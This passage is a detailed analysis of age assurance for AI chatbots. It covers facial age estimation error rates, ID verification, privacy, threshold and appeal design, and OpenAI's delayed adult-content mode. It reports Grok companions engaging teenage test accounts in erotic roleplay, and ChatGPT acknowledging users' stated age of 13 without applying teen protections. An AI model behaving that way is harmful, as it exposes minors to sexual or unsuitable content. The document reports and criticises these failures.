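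A signal that a user is a minor, such as a link to a parent's account, deserves more trust than a signal of adulthood, because hardly any adult links his account to a parent. A company can apply the minor-user rule in response to a minor signal without lifting it in response to an adult one. The absence of a parental link is almost no evidence of adulthood, since the minors with the least supervision are the least likely to have one.

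### Facial age estimation

The user takes a selfie, and a model trained on photographs of people of known age estimates the user's age. The software compares the estimate with an age threshold. It doesn't need to know who the person is, and it can delete the image immediately. In the Australian trial, the check typically took 40 seconds or less.

The largest public test comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of running vendors' algorithms on about eleven million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and police arrests. NIST has updated the results as vendors submit new versions, and the August 2025 edition lists 33 algorithms. On immigration-office photographs of people aged 18 to 24, the average error ranged from 2.2 years for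 the best algorithm to 5.9 for the worst.

Image quality also affects accuracy. Many algorithms did worse on the border photographs, which come from webcams and have lower contrast and more heads turned to the side. The newest algorithm from Yoti, a British vendor, was wrong by an average of 3.3 years with office photographs and 4.3 years with border photographs. A selfie taken in a dark bedroom is probably more like a border photograph. NIST tested only stored photographs, so its results don't cover disguises, make-up, pictures held up to a camera or users who try again after failing.

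### Why the pass mark has to be well above 18

An average error of two or three years sounds small, but it is large compared with the gap between a 17-year-old and an adult. Suppose an algorithm has an average error of 2.5 years and its errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age. The standard deviation is then about 3.1 years, which gives these results:

| Pass mark | Users aged 17½ who pass | Users aged 22 who fail |
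|---|---|---|
| 18 | 44% | 10% |
| 21 | 13% | 37% |
| 25 | 0.8% | 83% |

With a pass mark of 18, facial age estimation lets through nearly half of these minors. Raising the mark to 25 stops almost all of them but also stops most young adults, who then need another way to prove their age. The method is therefore useful for quickly clearing people who are plainly adults, but it is poor at separating a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

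Real algorithms let through more 17-year-olds than the bell curve predicts. In NIST's data, three algorithms from different developers each had an average error of 2.5 years on office photographs of young adults. With a pass mark of 25, they let through 2.7%, 5.5% and 6.4% of 17-year-olds, compared with 0.8% in the table. Some people look much older than they are, and the average error doesn't show how often that happens, so Hanaoka and colleagues warn against using it to judge an age gate. A buyer should ask the vendor what percentage of 17-year-olds pass at the mark the buyer intends to use.

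With an age threshold of 25, the 33 algorithms passed between 1.9% and 52% of 17-year-olds. Raising the threshold to 28 reduced the range to 0.5–26%. Younger teenagers are easier to screen out, and the best algorithms passed only about 0.1% of 14-year-olds at a threshold of 25.

NIST's more recent updates show gradual progress, but a company still can't set the mark at 18. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in May 2026 the lowest rate of wrong passes for a mark of 25 was 1.7%, with a margin of one percentage point, but it doesn't give the ages of the people tested. In February, the lowest average error for South Asian women was 2.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*.

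### Results near the threshold in Australia

The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial* (2025) tested age estimation systems from 13 vendors, mostly on school students, along with adults and young people acting as mystery shoppers. These live tests are closer to real use than tests on NIST's archive, and they include many people of the relevant ages. The best systems had an average error of 1.3 to 1.5 years.

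The report recommends a buffer, a range of estimates around the legal age that the company treats as inconclusive. In its example for an 18+ service, users estimated to be 21 or older get in, those estimated to be under 15 don't, and everyone in between has to prove their age another way. It adds that wrong passes at an 18+ gate "tend to zero" at around 21 or 22.

NIST's figures make that claim look optimistic, since even the best algorithm in the August 2025 edition passed nearly 2% of 17-year-olds with the pass mark set at 25. The trial's detailed tables cover gates at 13 and 16. At the 16+ gate, the systems wrongly passed 73% of 15-year-olds and 25% of children under 13, even after the testers had left out two vendors with consistently poor results. The report's text and tables also disagree in places. For example, the share of 16-year-olds rejected at that gate is 8.5% in the text but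 13.9% in the table. A service that wants to keep minors away from sexual content would be safer using NIST's figures to set its pass mark.

The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, objects that the trial had only one peer reviewer, whom the trial team appointed, and that an adviser from a digital-rights organisation resigned in protest. A company shouldn't treat the trial's favourable conclusions as independent scientific findings, though these objections don't make its measurements wrong.

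### Differences by sex and skin tone

Girls aged 14 to 17 were more likely than boys to pass as 25 or older with 30 of the 33 algorithms NIST tested. For Yoti's newest entry in the August 2025 edition, the rates were 5.6% for girls and 0.8% for boys. An age gate that relies on such an algorithm would expose girls to sexual content several times as often as boys, and the company wouldn't notice this from the overall error rate. The Australian trial also found that some systems were less accurate for female-presenting users near the thresholds.

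NIST compares results by six regions of birth rather than by skin tone, which it considers hard to recover reliably from photographs. The differences between regions vary by algorithm. One algorithm from Innovatrics passed 17% of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and 2% of those born in Eastern Europe, while one from Dermalog passed 13% and 31%, respectively. No single correction would fix both, so a company has to look at the results for the algorithm it plans to buy and the people it expects to serve.

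The Australian testers grouped people by skin tone, using the six-step Fitzpatrick scale from dermatology. The average error in estimated age was 2.55 years for the two lightest types, 2.60 for the middle two and 3.01 for the two darkest. The Age Check Certification Scheme judged the difference acceptable under the four-fifths rule, which American regulators devised to detect discrimination in hiring. The scheme divided each group's error by the average of the groups and accepted any ratio between 0.80 and 1.25. The ratio for the darkest group was 1.11.

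Average error is a weak test of fairness for an age gate because it doesn't show whether the software overestimated or underestimated ages, and only overestimates let minors in. The same report elsewhere describes more wrong passes among users with darker skin. Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial’s statement on bias called into question in data analysis* describes a Guardian analysis of the trial data, which found the software less accurate for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background. The trial acknowledges that it tested too few First Nations people to be sure of its results for them.

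Underestimates harm a different group. A 30-year-old woman whom the software estimates to be 23 has to show proof of age, while a man of the same age may not. If she has no document to show, she stays in the under-18 experience.

### Age verification

Age verification relies on a record of the user's age instead of an estimate. Usually, the user photographs a passport, driving licence or identity card, and the software reads the date of birth, looks for signs of forgery, and then compares the photograph on the document with a live selfie. Some vendors use other records. Luciditi, one of the firms in the Australian trial, can read the chip in a passport or check bank and phone-company data.

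The date of birth on a genuine identity document is nearly always right. Most errors arise when someone presents another person's document, which the comparison with a selfie is meant to catch. A check that only reads the date is weak evidence of the user's age, because a child may be able to use a parent's document.

Verification excludes more people than any other method. The Age Check Certification Scheme lists First Nations and Torres Strait Islander people, recent migrants and younger users as less likely to hold official identification. An 18-year-old who has never driven or travelled abroad may have no document to show, even though she is now old enough to view adult content. Persona accepts several kinds of document, including residency permits and employment cards, but each must show a full name, a date of birth and a clear photograph.

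If a company lets users choose between a selfie and a document, adults without documents can take the selfie, and adults who look young or have no camera can show a document. An adult who looks young and has no document fails both checks, so the company needs another method, such as checking bank or phone records.

### Privacy, retention and breaches

An age check for sexual content can reveal more than the user's age. A file that links a passport to an account on an erotic chatbot would be useful to a blackmailer, and the user can't change their face or date of birth after a leak. The safest practice is therefore for no one to keep the data.

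Persona deletes uploaded documents and selfies within seven days of the check, according to OpenAI. OpenAI never receives them, but it receives a date of birth or an estimated age. Seven days is reasonable if Persona needs the time to investigate fraud, though it is longer than a simple age check requires. Most facial estimation vendors in the Australian trial deleted the image immediately or processed it on the user's device. But Biometric Update's *Private effective age verification is possible Australia Age Assurance Technology Trial* quotes an early finding that some providers were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace individual users' checks. The testers considered retaining data for this purpose unnecessary and disproportionate.

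The Discord breach shows how a good deletion rule can fail. In October 2025 the chat platform disclosed that attackers had broken into a customer-service contractor's systems and might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The contractor held the photographs because it handled age appeals. Companies often design the main age check carefully and then ask the people it got wrong to send a document to a support desk. A deletion rule has to cover appeals, support tickets and backups, and the contract with each outside firm should set the same deletion deadline.

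Age prediction needs no documents, but it also intrudes on the user's privacy. The company infers his age from conversations he may have thought were private, and keeps revising its estimate. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT is already introducing age prediction* called it "a tad alarming" that sites have enough information to do this, and noted that Discord had just announced a similar system. A ChatGPT user can avoid the prediction only by letting Persona scan his face or passport, if that option is open to him.

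In a better design, an outside firm checks the document or face and tells the service only whether the user is over 18, without passing on a name, image or date of birth. Verifymy, another vendor in the trial, works this way. Persona gives OpenAI more than this when it sends a full date of birth, although the date lets OpenAI move a verified 17-year-old to the adult version on their 18th birthday.

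The checking firm may still learn which services a person visits, which matters if one of them is an erotic chatbot. A reusable credential can prevent this. A trusted body checks the user's age once and puts a digitally signed proof on the user's phone. The phone can later show a service that the user is over 18 without contacting that body. The European Commission released a prototype of such an app in July 2025. The Age Check Certification Scheme advises against basing the credential on a facial estimate, because a probable age isn't a fixed fact that an issuer can vouch for. People without documents would therefore find it hard to get the most private kind of proof.

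A credential shows only that the phone holds proof of someone's adulthood, so the phone should ask for its owner's fingerprint, face or code before each use. The service can then record just the answer, the date and the method. Since an adult can't become a minor again, the service never has to repeat the check because of age alone.

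## Setting the age threshold and correcting mistakes

Most users never prove their age with a credential or a passport, so the company can only estimate the probability that they are under 18. It has to decide how high that probability must be before it treats someone as a minor. It will misclassify some users, so it also needs a way to correct mistakes.

### From a probability to a decision

An age-prediction model gives each account a score for the chance that its user is a minor. Accounts that score at or above a threshold the company sets get the under-18 experience, and the rest get the adult version. The company would treat a user who scored 30% as an adult if the threshold were 50%, but as a minor if it were 20%.

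No threshold separates minors from adults perfectly, because their scores overlap. A 17-year-old with a full-time job and a 19-year-old in her first year at university might both score 30%, so any threshold that flags one also flags the other. With the same model, lowering the threshold catches more minors but flags more adults, and raising it does the reverse. Only a better model or more evidence about each user can reduce both errors at once.

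To pick a threshold, the company can decide how much worse it is to miss a minor than to flag an adult. Suppose it considers a missed minor nine times as bad. If an account scores 10%, treating the user as an adult carries a 10% risk of the worse mistake, and treating the user as a minor carries a 90% risk of the milder one. The expected harms are equal, so the company should flag accounts that score above 10%. In general, if a missed minor is *k* times as bad as a flagged adult, the threshold is 1/(*k* + 1). That gives 50% if the mistakes are equally bad and 1% if a missed minor is 99 times as bad.

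The formula works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, meaning that about one in ten accounts scored at 10% belongs to a minor. A model can rank users well and still get the probabilities wrong, so the company has to check the scores against users whose ages it knows.

### The reported 12%

The best-known figure for how many minors ChatGPT fails to identify comes from a Wall Street Journal report, posted on 16 March 2026, on OpenAI's plans for an adult-content mode (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Advisers Alarmed as ChatGPT May Soon Let Users Have Erotic Conversations*, 2026). According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* (2026), the Journal found that the system had "at one point" mistaken minors for adults about 12% of the time. OpenAI replied that its age-prediction algorithm meets industry standards and that no such system will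 ever be completely foolproof.

Neither Engadget nor The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which gives the same figure, reports when or on which users OpenAI measured the rate, or what share of adults the model flagged at the same threshold. Without that share, the 12% is little help in judging the model's quality, because any system can avoid missing minors by flagging everybody.

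Both outlets apply the rate to an estimated total of about 100 million underage users a week and conclude that millions of them could have reached erotic chats. The calculation gives 12 million, but some of those teenagers gave their real age at sign-up and would be in the under-18 experience whatever the model predicted.

No later figure seems to be public. In August, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media pointed out in Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI had published no rate for either kind of error.

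The most detailed outside test is *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of Common Sense Media. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then behaved like young teenagers in more than 160 chats over seven days. They mentioned puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* reports 982 prompts.

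The test covered only a few accounts, all based in the San Francisco area, so it can't establish a miss rate. A week of use also provides little history for a model that relies partly on usage patterns over time. But the system needs no history to act on the statement "I'm 13", so its failure to do so is harder to excuse. According to Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children*, OpenAI disputed the assessment, saying that much of the testing may have happened before parental controls were fully active. That reply doesn't address the accounts registered to adults.

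### One million accounts

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts and minors hold 10% of them. The table compares two thresholds for the same model. The 12% figure comes from the reporting on ChatGPT, and the other inputs are illustrative.

| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of minors missed | 12% (reported) | 5% (illustrative) |
| Share of adults flagged | 5% (illustrative) | 15% (illustrative) |
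| Minors in the adult pool | 12,000 | 5,000 |
| Adults in the under-18 experience | 45,000 | 135,000 |
| Minors as a share of the adult pool | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Adults as a share of flagged accounts | 34% | 59% |

The stricter threshold keeps another 7,000 minors out of the adult version and puts another 90,000 adults into the under-18 experience, or about 13 adults for each minor. The change is worth making only if the company considers misclassifying a minor at least 13 times as bad as misclassifying an adult.

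The shares in the last two rows are easy to misread. At the looser threshold, minors make up only 1.4% of the adult pool, mainly because adults outnumber them nine to one on the service, but the system still misses about one minor in eight. At the stricter threshold, most flagged users are adults, but the model is still far better than chance, since 90% of accounts picked at random would belong to adults.

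These shares also depend on how many users are minors. If minors held only 2% of the accounts, 74% of those flagged under the looser threshold would belong to adults. A company that copies its threshold from a service with younger users will therefore flag more adults for each minor it finds.

### What the adult version permits

If a product refuses explicit content to everyone, a minor mistaken for an adult doesn't get erotica. The minor still loses other protections, such as the limits on romantic roleplay and extreme dieting content, but the error does less harm than it would in a product that offers explicit scenes.

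Opening an adult-content mode makes each missed minor a more serious error but doesn't improve the model. If the company now considers a missed minor 49 times as bad as a flagged adult, up from nine, its threshold should fall from 10% to 2%. If it keeps the threshold at 10%, all 12,000 minors in the adult pool could reach explicit content on the day the mode opens.

A lower threshold for the whole product would restrict many adults who have no interest in erotica. The company can avoid this by applying two thresholds to the same score, for example 10% for the under-18 experience and 2% for explicit content. A woman who scores 5% would keep the ordinary adult version and have to prove her age only for explicit stories.

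### Notice and appeal

A notice to a newly flagged user should explain what has changed and how to appeal. It shouldn't mention anything they have discussed, because a relative or colleague may see it. The company also has good reason to leave out the signals behind the decision, since listing them would show minors what to hide. An adult who hasn't seen those signals can't dispute them, so the appeal has to rest on new evidence of age, which Persona's check provides.

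Not every adult can appeal this way, since OpenAI doesn't guarantee the check to someone flagged from the start. In late November, OpenAI was also warning that a temporary fault made its mobile apps show a "Verify age" option to some people who couldn't use it. It gave an email address for questions and objections about age prediction. A company that restricts adults based on a guess about their age should offer them a second way to appeal, such as a review by a trained employee.

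There is little evidence on how many adults need an appeal. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the worldwide rollout had put some adults in teen mode, and that they worried about their privacy if they had to prove their age, but it gives no error rate. Complaints are a poor guide to the total because an adult who uses ChatGPT only for spreadsheets may never notice that she is in the teen version, while someone writing a war novel will notice quickly.

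OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people appeal, how many succeed or how long they wait. A success rate alone would be misleading, because a rate of 95% might only mean that adults appeal and minors don't. The company would learn more by inviting a random sample of flagged users to verify their age, though it couldn't tell whether those who declined were minors or adults protecting their privacy.

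Appeals also let some minors through. At the looser threshold, the system correctly flags 88,000 minors. If a tenth of them tried a selfie check and 5% of those passed, 440 would enter the adult version. That pass rate is illustrative but within the range NIST found for 17-year-olds when the pass mark was an estimated age of 25. On ChatGPT these mistakes would be hard to reverse, because OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once its user has verified their age.

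### Repeated predictions

Each new prediction may catch a minor the system missed before, but it may also flag an adult by mistake. Suppose the system has a 1% chance of flagging an adult each month. If the months were independent, it would flag about 11% of adults at least once in a year. The real figure would be lower, since an account that looks adult in March will usually look adult in April. Even so, a company that measures its error rate on a single day will underestimate how many adults it eventually restricts.

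An account with a score close to the threshold might also switch back and forth between the adult and under-18 versions. The company can prevent most of this by making it harder to leave the under-18 version than to enter it. With a threshold of 10%, for example, it might move an account back to the adult version only after the score falls below 3% or the user verifies their age.

An adult wrongly flagged as a minor may have explicit stories saved in her account. The company should hide them during her appeal but not delete them, so that it can restore them if she wins.

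### Shared accounts and devices

ChatGPT applies the teen version by account rather than by device. Pragya Misra, OpenAI's head of strategy and global affairs in India, told The Indian Express that a teenager and an adult with separate accounts on one device can each get the right version.

A mother and son who share one account are harder to handle. The account's history mixes her work questions with his homework, and whichever version the company chooses is wrong for one of them. If she verifies her age, her son also gets the adult version whenever he uses her login.

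A company with an adult-content mode should therefore ask for a code or fingerprint before it shows explicit content, even on a verified account. It should also keep responding to statements about age in the conversation.

### A user who says she is 15

When a user mentions an age, the company first has to work out whose age it is. The following messages all come from accounts that the system treats as adult accounts.

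| Message | Likely meaning | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm 15 and my mum took my phone" | The user is a minor | Apply the minor-user rule at once and move the account to the under-18 experience |
| "My son is 15" | The message describes someone else | Nothing |
| "When I was 15, we moved to Leeds" | The user is describing the past | Nothing |
| "I'm 15", in the middle of a roleplay | Either the user or the character is 15 | End any sexual content, which the depicted-minor rule forbids in both cases, and look for other signs of the user's age |
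| "Joking, I'm 30", after saying she was 15 | Unclear, since a minor might also write this | Keep the restrictions until the user verifies |
| "I'm 15", on an account that an adult has verified | Someone else may be using the account | Apply the minor-user rule in that conversation, and require a new check before allowing explicit content again |

A plain statement of this kind should outweigh almost any prediction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model gave the account a 5% chance of belonging to a minor and that minors are 100 times as likely as adults to write the first message in the table. That message then raises the odds that the user is a minor from 5:95 to 500:95, a probability of about 84%. The retraction barely lowers this probability, because a minor who has just lost access has as much reason to retract the statement as an adult who was joking.

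The Youth AI Safety Institute's test suggests that ChatGPT does not use what users write in chat to classify their accounts. Replies that mention the user's age can then mislead parents into thinking the teen protections are on. OpenAI has said that it applies them to anyone who states an age from 13 to 17, but the result suggests that this may cover only an age entered at sign-up.

A company can build the missing link by having the model, or a separate classifier, send the account system an age flag and the words that prompted it. The flag should take effect immediately, and a reviewer or a successful age check can remove it later. If the company waited for a review, a minor could continue a romantic roleplay for hours after giving her age.

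### An eighteenth birthday

OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* describes an automatic move to the adult version, which the company is introducing gradually. The user gets a notice about a week beforehand and a reminder on the day or shortly before. A linked parent also gets a notice. OpenAI then switches off the teen protections and ends the parental link, though the user can set it up again. The user can also turn on a setting that reduces sensitive content, but this doesn't restore all the teen protections.

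The recorded birthday may be wrong, so OpenAI lets users under 18 say so and go through the age check. Few teenagers will do this, since it would leave them with a more restricted product. Parents have more reason to correct the mistake and probably know the child's real age, but OpenAI doesn't let them verify a teenager's age and instead advises them to talk to the teenager about doing so.

A parent's objection could instead pause the move until the user verifies their age. This would give a controlling parent some power over an 18-year-old, but only until the check is finished. If the user had no way to verify, the pause would need a time limit or a human review. For explicit content, the company should ask for proof of age whether or not a parent objects, because a birth date typed by a child doesn't become better evidence once the birthday passes.

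A user's 18th birthday doesn't change the ages of the characters in a saved roleplay. If he was 17 when he began a scene as himself, and the character is still 17, the depicted-minor rule still forbids sexual content in that scene.

### When the evidence is inconclusive

OpenAI gives users of uncertain age the under-18 experience by default. In September 2025, it said that it puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. The main argument for this default is that a minor misclassified as an adult, unlike an adult misclassified as a minor, has no reason to correct the mistake, and correcting it later can't undo a month of romantic roleplay.

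The default has a large effect on new accounts, because the model can rely on little more than the user's stated age and the share of minors among similar accounts. If that share is 10%, a 5% threshold puts every new user in the under-18 experience, while a 20% threshold puts none of them there. The test accounts registered to 19-year-olds stayed in the adult version, and nobody asked the testers for proof of age. OpenAI therefore seems to accept an unverified adult age at first, which is more lenient than its stated default suggests.

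Adults who want access object that the company is treating them as children without evidence. Sam Altman made part of their case in October 2025 when he wrote that OpenAI is "not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025). He called user freedom an important part of its mission and compared the precautions for minors to those for R-rated films. The comparison leaves out the loss of privacy, since a cinema cashier looks at a customer only once.

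Appealing also reduces an adult's privacy, because she has to show her face or an identity document to regain the access she had before. Biometric Update criticises OpenAI for calling the check "fast" and "simple" without plainly labelling it as biometric. OpenAI does let people keep using the teen version of ChatGPT without verifying their age. That is reasonable for someone who wants help with a spreadsheet but works poorly for a war novelist, since the teen version also reduces graphic violence.

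These objections are strongest where the under-18 experience restricts much more than sex and romance. For sexual content and romantic roleplay, the default is justified, because an adult loses only that material while proving their age, whereas mistaking a minor for an adult exposes the minor to it. For a graphic account of a battle, that mistake matters less, so the company can set a higher threshold. A company that can't offer every adult a working appeal should limit the restrictions on users of uncertain age to sexual content and romantic roleplay.

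## Opening sexual content to adults only

An adult-content mode makes each mistake about age more serious, because the model no longer refuses explicit requests from minors mistaken for adults. Suppose 2,400 such minors each ask for an explicit story. If the mode is off and the model wrongly complies with one request in a hundred, about 24 of them get the story, compared with all 2,400 if the mode is on.

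Opening sexual content to adults only doesn't change the depicted-minor rule. OpenAI has been considering an adults-only mode since 2024 but hasn't opened one, for reasons that any other company would also have to address.

### From "grown-up mode" to an indefinite hold

In May 2024, OpenAI wrote in the first Model Spec that it was exploring whether it could responsibly offer sexual content "in age-appropriate contexts". Joanne Jang, who helped write the document, told NPR that the company wanted a conversation about whether it should always ban erotic text and nude images (Michigan Public, 2024). That December, Sam Altman agreed with a user on X who wanted an adult mode (Harshit, 2024).

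OpenAI loosened the Model Spec in February 2025 with no age condition, and some headlines said that ChatGPT could now write erotica. Kowatek's *ChatGPT can now write erotica as OpenAI eases up on AI paternalism* points out that the change was a general policy for all users rather than a separate mode.

In mid-October 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had managed to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could now relax its restrictions, according to PinkNews' *ChatGPT erotica is coming, announces OpenAI boss* (2025). In December, with fuller age checks in place, the company would allow "erotica for verified adults", but only for those who asked for it. A day later, in a post quoted in Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Would Like Us All to Be Grown-Ups*, he said that erotica had been just one example of more freedom for adults. Semafor's *OpenAI reverses policy to allow erotica on ChatGPT*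 (2025) reported that the remark about erotica was unplanned and surprised the company's press team.

OpenAI did not launch adult mode in December. Fidji Simo, its head of applications, gave early 2026 as the new date, according to Built In's *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content*. The company confirmed another delay on 6 March 2026, according to Fast Company's *OpenAI's delayed 'adult mode' underscores the challenges of age-gating AI* (2026). On 25 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the mode indefinitely.

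In early September OpenAI still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotica, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). OpenAI published a new edition of the Model Spec on 29 October, but none of the changes listed in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) concerns adult content. News coverage up to mid-November mentions no launch, so the mode still seems to be on hold in December 2026.

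### Stated and reported reasons

OpenAI has given two different explanations. In early March, a spokesperson said the company was delaying the mode to focus on work that mattered more to more users, including intelligence, personality and personalisation, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI has some bad news for ChatGPT's horniest users* (2026). Less than three weeks later, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it wanted long-term research on the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachments before it decided. The need for research is a much better reason to wait than scheduling, but it is hard to reconcile with Altman's claim in October that the company had the mental-health problems under control.

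The Wall Street Journal and the Financial Times reported the other reasons. According to the Journal, all eight members of OpenAI's council on wellbeing and AI objected in January. They expected that erotica would foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, thinking of users who had died by suicide after growing attached to ChatGPT, warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The Decoder adds that employees worried that people might use it compulsively, drift towards more extreme content and replace real relationships with it.

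Investors also objected, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". In October, many had expected the product to be lucrative. The headline on O'Brien (2025), in *Dating chatbot expert*, quotes a prediction that erotica would bring the company "quick money".

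Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much each reason counted. The council's objections were probably not enough by themselves, because OpenAI had already told the council it would go ahead anyway. The company also dismissed its vice-president for product policy, who had opposed the mode. Thubron reports in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that OpenAI said the dismissal concerned a discrimination complaint, which the vice-president denies, and not her opposition. The dispute doesn't help explain the hold.

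The reports also disagree about how often the system misjudges age. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10% and takes it to mean that the system could misclassify one user in ten. The Journal reports that the system took 12% of minors for adults. The Next Web's figure may be a loose rounding of that number, but it describes errors across all users, not just minors. On a service with a million accounts, misclassifying one user in ten would put 100,000 people in the wrong version, and most of them could be adults.

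### Text, images and voice

Accounts of what the mode would have produced seem to conflict. The possibility of nude images came up in Jang's 2024 interview, and the Model Spec's erotica rule covers text, audio and images. By March 2026 the plan was narrower. Engadget reported that the mode would not generate explicit images, audio or video, and that an OpenAI spokesperson had called the output smut rather than pornography.

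The timing of the statements explains most of the conflict between them, because OpenAI first considered including images and later planned a text-only launch. The Decoder describes the text-only restriction as applying at launch, a qualification missing from Engadget's headline. OpenAI doesn't appear to have promised to exclude images permanently.

Starting with text makes sense because it avoids training an image model on sexual pictures and producing realistic fake nudes like those users made with Grok. A text-only mode would also have fallen outside the British duty to check ages for pornographic images, though Australia's rules on sexual conversation would still have applied. But limiting the mode to text doesn't address the council's main worry, since people grow attached to a chatbot through conversation.

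### Pressure on the depicted-minor rule

The Next Web reports that OpenAI's engineers found it harder than expected to make models they had trained to avoid sexual content produce it reliably. Models trained on data that included sexual content also generated scenarios involving incest and bestiality, which were difficult to filter out. The Decoder similarly reports that the company struggled to allow erotica while reliably blocking non-consensual scenarios and CSAM.

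If these accounts are right, a company that trains away a model's general tendency to avoid sexual content has to replace it with a more precise safeguard, such as a classifier that checks characters' ages in explicit scenes.

OpenAI's latest child-safety tools don't fill that gap. *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, announced a classifier for abuse images. In early tests with partner organisations, it flagged 48% fewer images and found just as many abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). This nearly doubles the share of flagged images that are abusive, which saves reviewers a lot of distressing work. But the classifier scans images, and a text-only adult mode doesn't produce any.

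The company also introduced a warning screen and a 24-hour account suspension for people who try to generate CSAM or related content. Borderline requests would become more common in an adult-content mode, because users would write explicit scenes with characters whose ages are sometimes unclear. A writer who forgot to say that her "students" are postgraduates should get a refusal and an explanation, while suspension should be reserved for clear attempts to generate prohibited content.

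### Three gates compared

Altman promised erotica for "verified" adults, but Fast Company reports that the adult mode relies on ChatGPT's existing age prediction and that only people who contest the result verify their age.

The service with a million accounts can be used to compare the two designs and a third that requires both checks. It has 100,000 minors, and its prediction model misses 12,000 of them and flags 45,000 adults as minors. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of minors try to open the mode, whichever group the system has put them in, and that verification wrongly passes 3% of the minors who take it.

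| Gate | Minors admitted | What adults face |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction, with verification on appeal | 2,928 | Only flagged adults have to verify |
| Verification for everyone | 600 | Every adult who wants the mode has to verify |
| Both, with no appeal against the prediction | 72 | Every adult who wants the mode has to verify, and the 45,000 flagged adults can't use it at all |

Under the first gate, 2,400 of the missed minors try to get in, and all of them succeed without verification. The system has flagged another 17,600 minors who try, and 3% of them, or 528, pass verification on appeal. If the service verifies everyone, 20,000 minors try and 600 pass. If it requires both checks, only the 2,400 missed minors reach verification, and 72 pass.

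More generally, if prediction misses a share *m* of minors and verification wrongly passes a share *v*, the first gate admits *m* + (1 − *m*)*v* of the minors who try, the second admits *v*, and the third admits *mv*. The first share is never smaller than the second. Using prediction to excuse people from verification therefore can't keep out more minors than verifying everyone, no matter how good the prediction model is, provided the appeal uses the same check. Even with perfect verification, the first gate would still admit the 2,400 minors who are never checked.

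These figures assume, probably too optimistically, that a minor who fools one check is no more likely than any other minor to fool the second. A bearded 17-year-old with a full-time job may pass for an adult both in a selfie check and in a model that estimates age from habits. In the extreme case, the model misses all 600 minors who can pass verification, and requiring both checks admits 600 instead of 72. The first gate would then admit 2,400, which is still by far the worst result.

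The third gate admits few minors, but it is too strict, because a 40-year-old whom the model has flagged could show her passport and still not get in. It would be better to give flagged users a second check of a different kind, such as a document if the first check was a selfie. If the second check also wrongly passed 3% of minors and its errors were independent of the first's, about 16 of the 528 flagged minors who passed the first would pass again. Adding the 72 from before gives 88 minors in total, and flagged adults could get in.

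ChatGPT reportedly has 100 million underage users a week, a thousand times as many as in this example. At the same rates, the first gate would admit 2.9 million of them and verification for everyone would admit 600,000. The real numbers would be lower if ChatGPT barred teenagers who gave their true age at sign-up from appealing, but even a 3% error rate admits many children on a service this large.

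### Services that already offer sexual chat

Adults can already have sexual conversations with a chatbot. In 2025 xAI added a "companion mode" to Grok, with characters including a highly sexualised anime persona called Ani (Fortune, 2025).

Common Sense Media tested Grok with teenage accounts between November 2025 and January 2026. It reported that xAI didn't verify ages, that Grok seemed to miss hints that a user was a teenager, and that Grok's companions would take part in erotic roleplay. The mobile app had a Kids Mode, but the testers still got inappropriate material with it on. In effect, xAI relied on users to declare their ages and on parents to switch on Kids Mode. xAI may have changed this since.

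In February 2023 Italy's data-protection authority ordered Luka, the company that makes the companion app Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app had no real age check. Luka later added one. When the authority fined the company €5 million in 2025, it found the new check still had defects.

Neither investigation measured what share of minors got through, so we can't use them to improve the example's inputs. If a gate relies on declared age and every minor who wants explicit content is willing to enter a false date of birth, *v* is 100% and all 20,000 who try get in. Even OpenAI's reported design was a considerable improvement on that.

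Replika also shows the risk of closing such a mode. Luka removed erotic roleplay in early 2023, and many users described the change as losing a partner. The following month, it restored the feature for people who had joined before the removal. OpenAI avoided this problem by stopping before any users had access.

### The case for an adult-content mode

The simplest argument for allowing sexual content for adults is that they may lawfully read and write erotica, and a company that forbids it is imposing its own taste. Bookshops already sell explicit romance novels to adults, but a writer in that genre currently has a tool that will help with every chapter except the explicit ones. The argument is strong for fiction but weaker for a chatbot that plays a lover, because the company is then selling something closer to a relationship than a book.

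Some adults do want sexual content from chatbots, though how many is uncertain. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Fortune (2025) that the announcement looked like a signal to users who had been asking for this. Fortune also cited a survey by Vantage Point Counseling Services in which nearly one adult in three reported an intimate or romantic relationship with a chatbot. That figure seems far too high for the general population, and counselling firms don't usually conduct polls.

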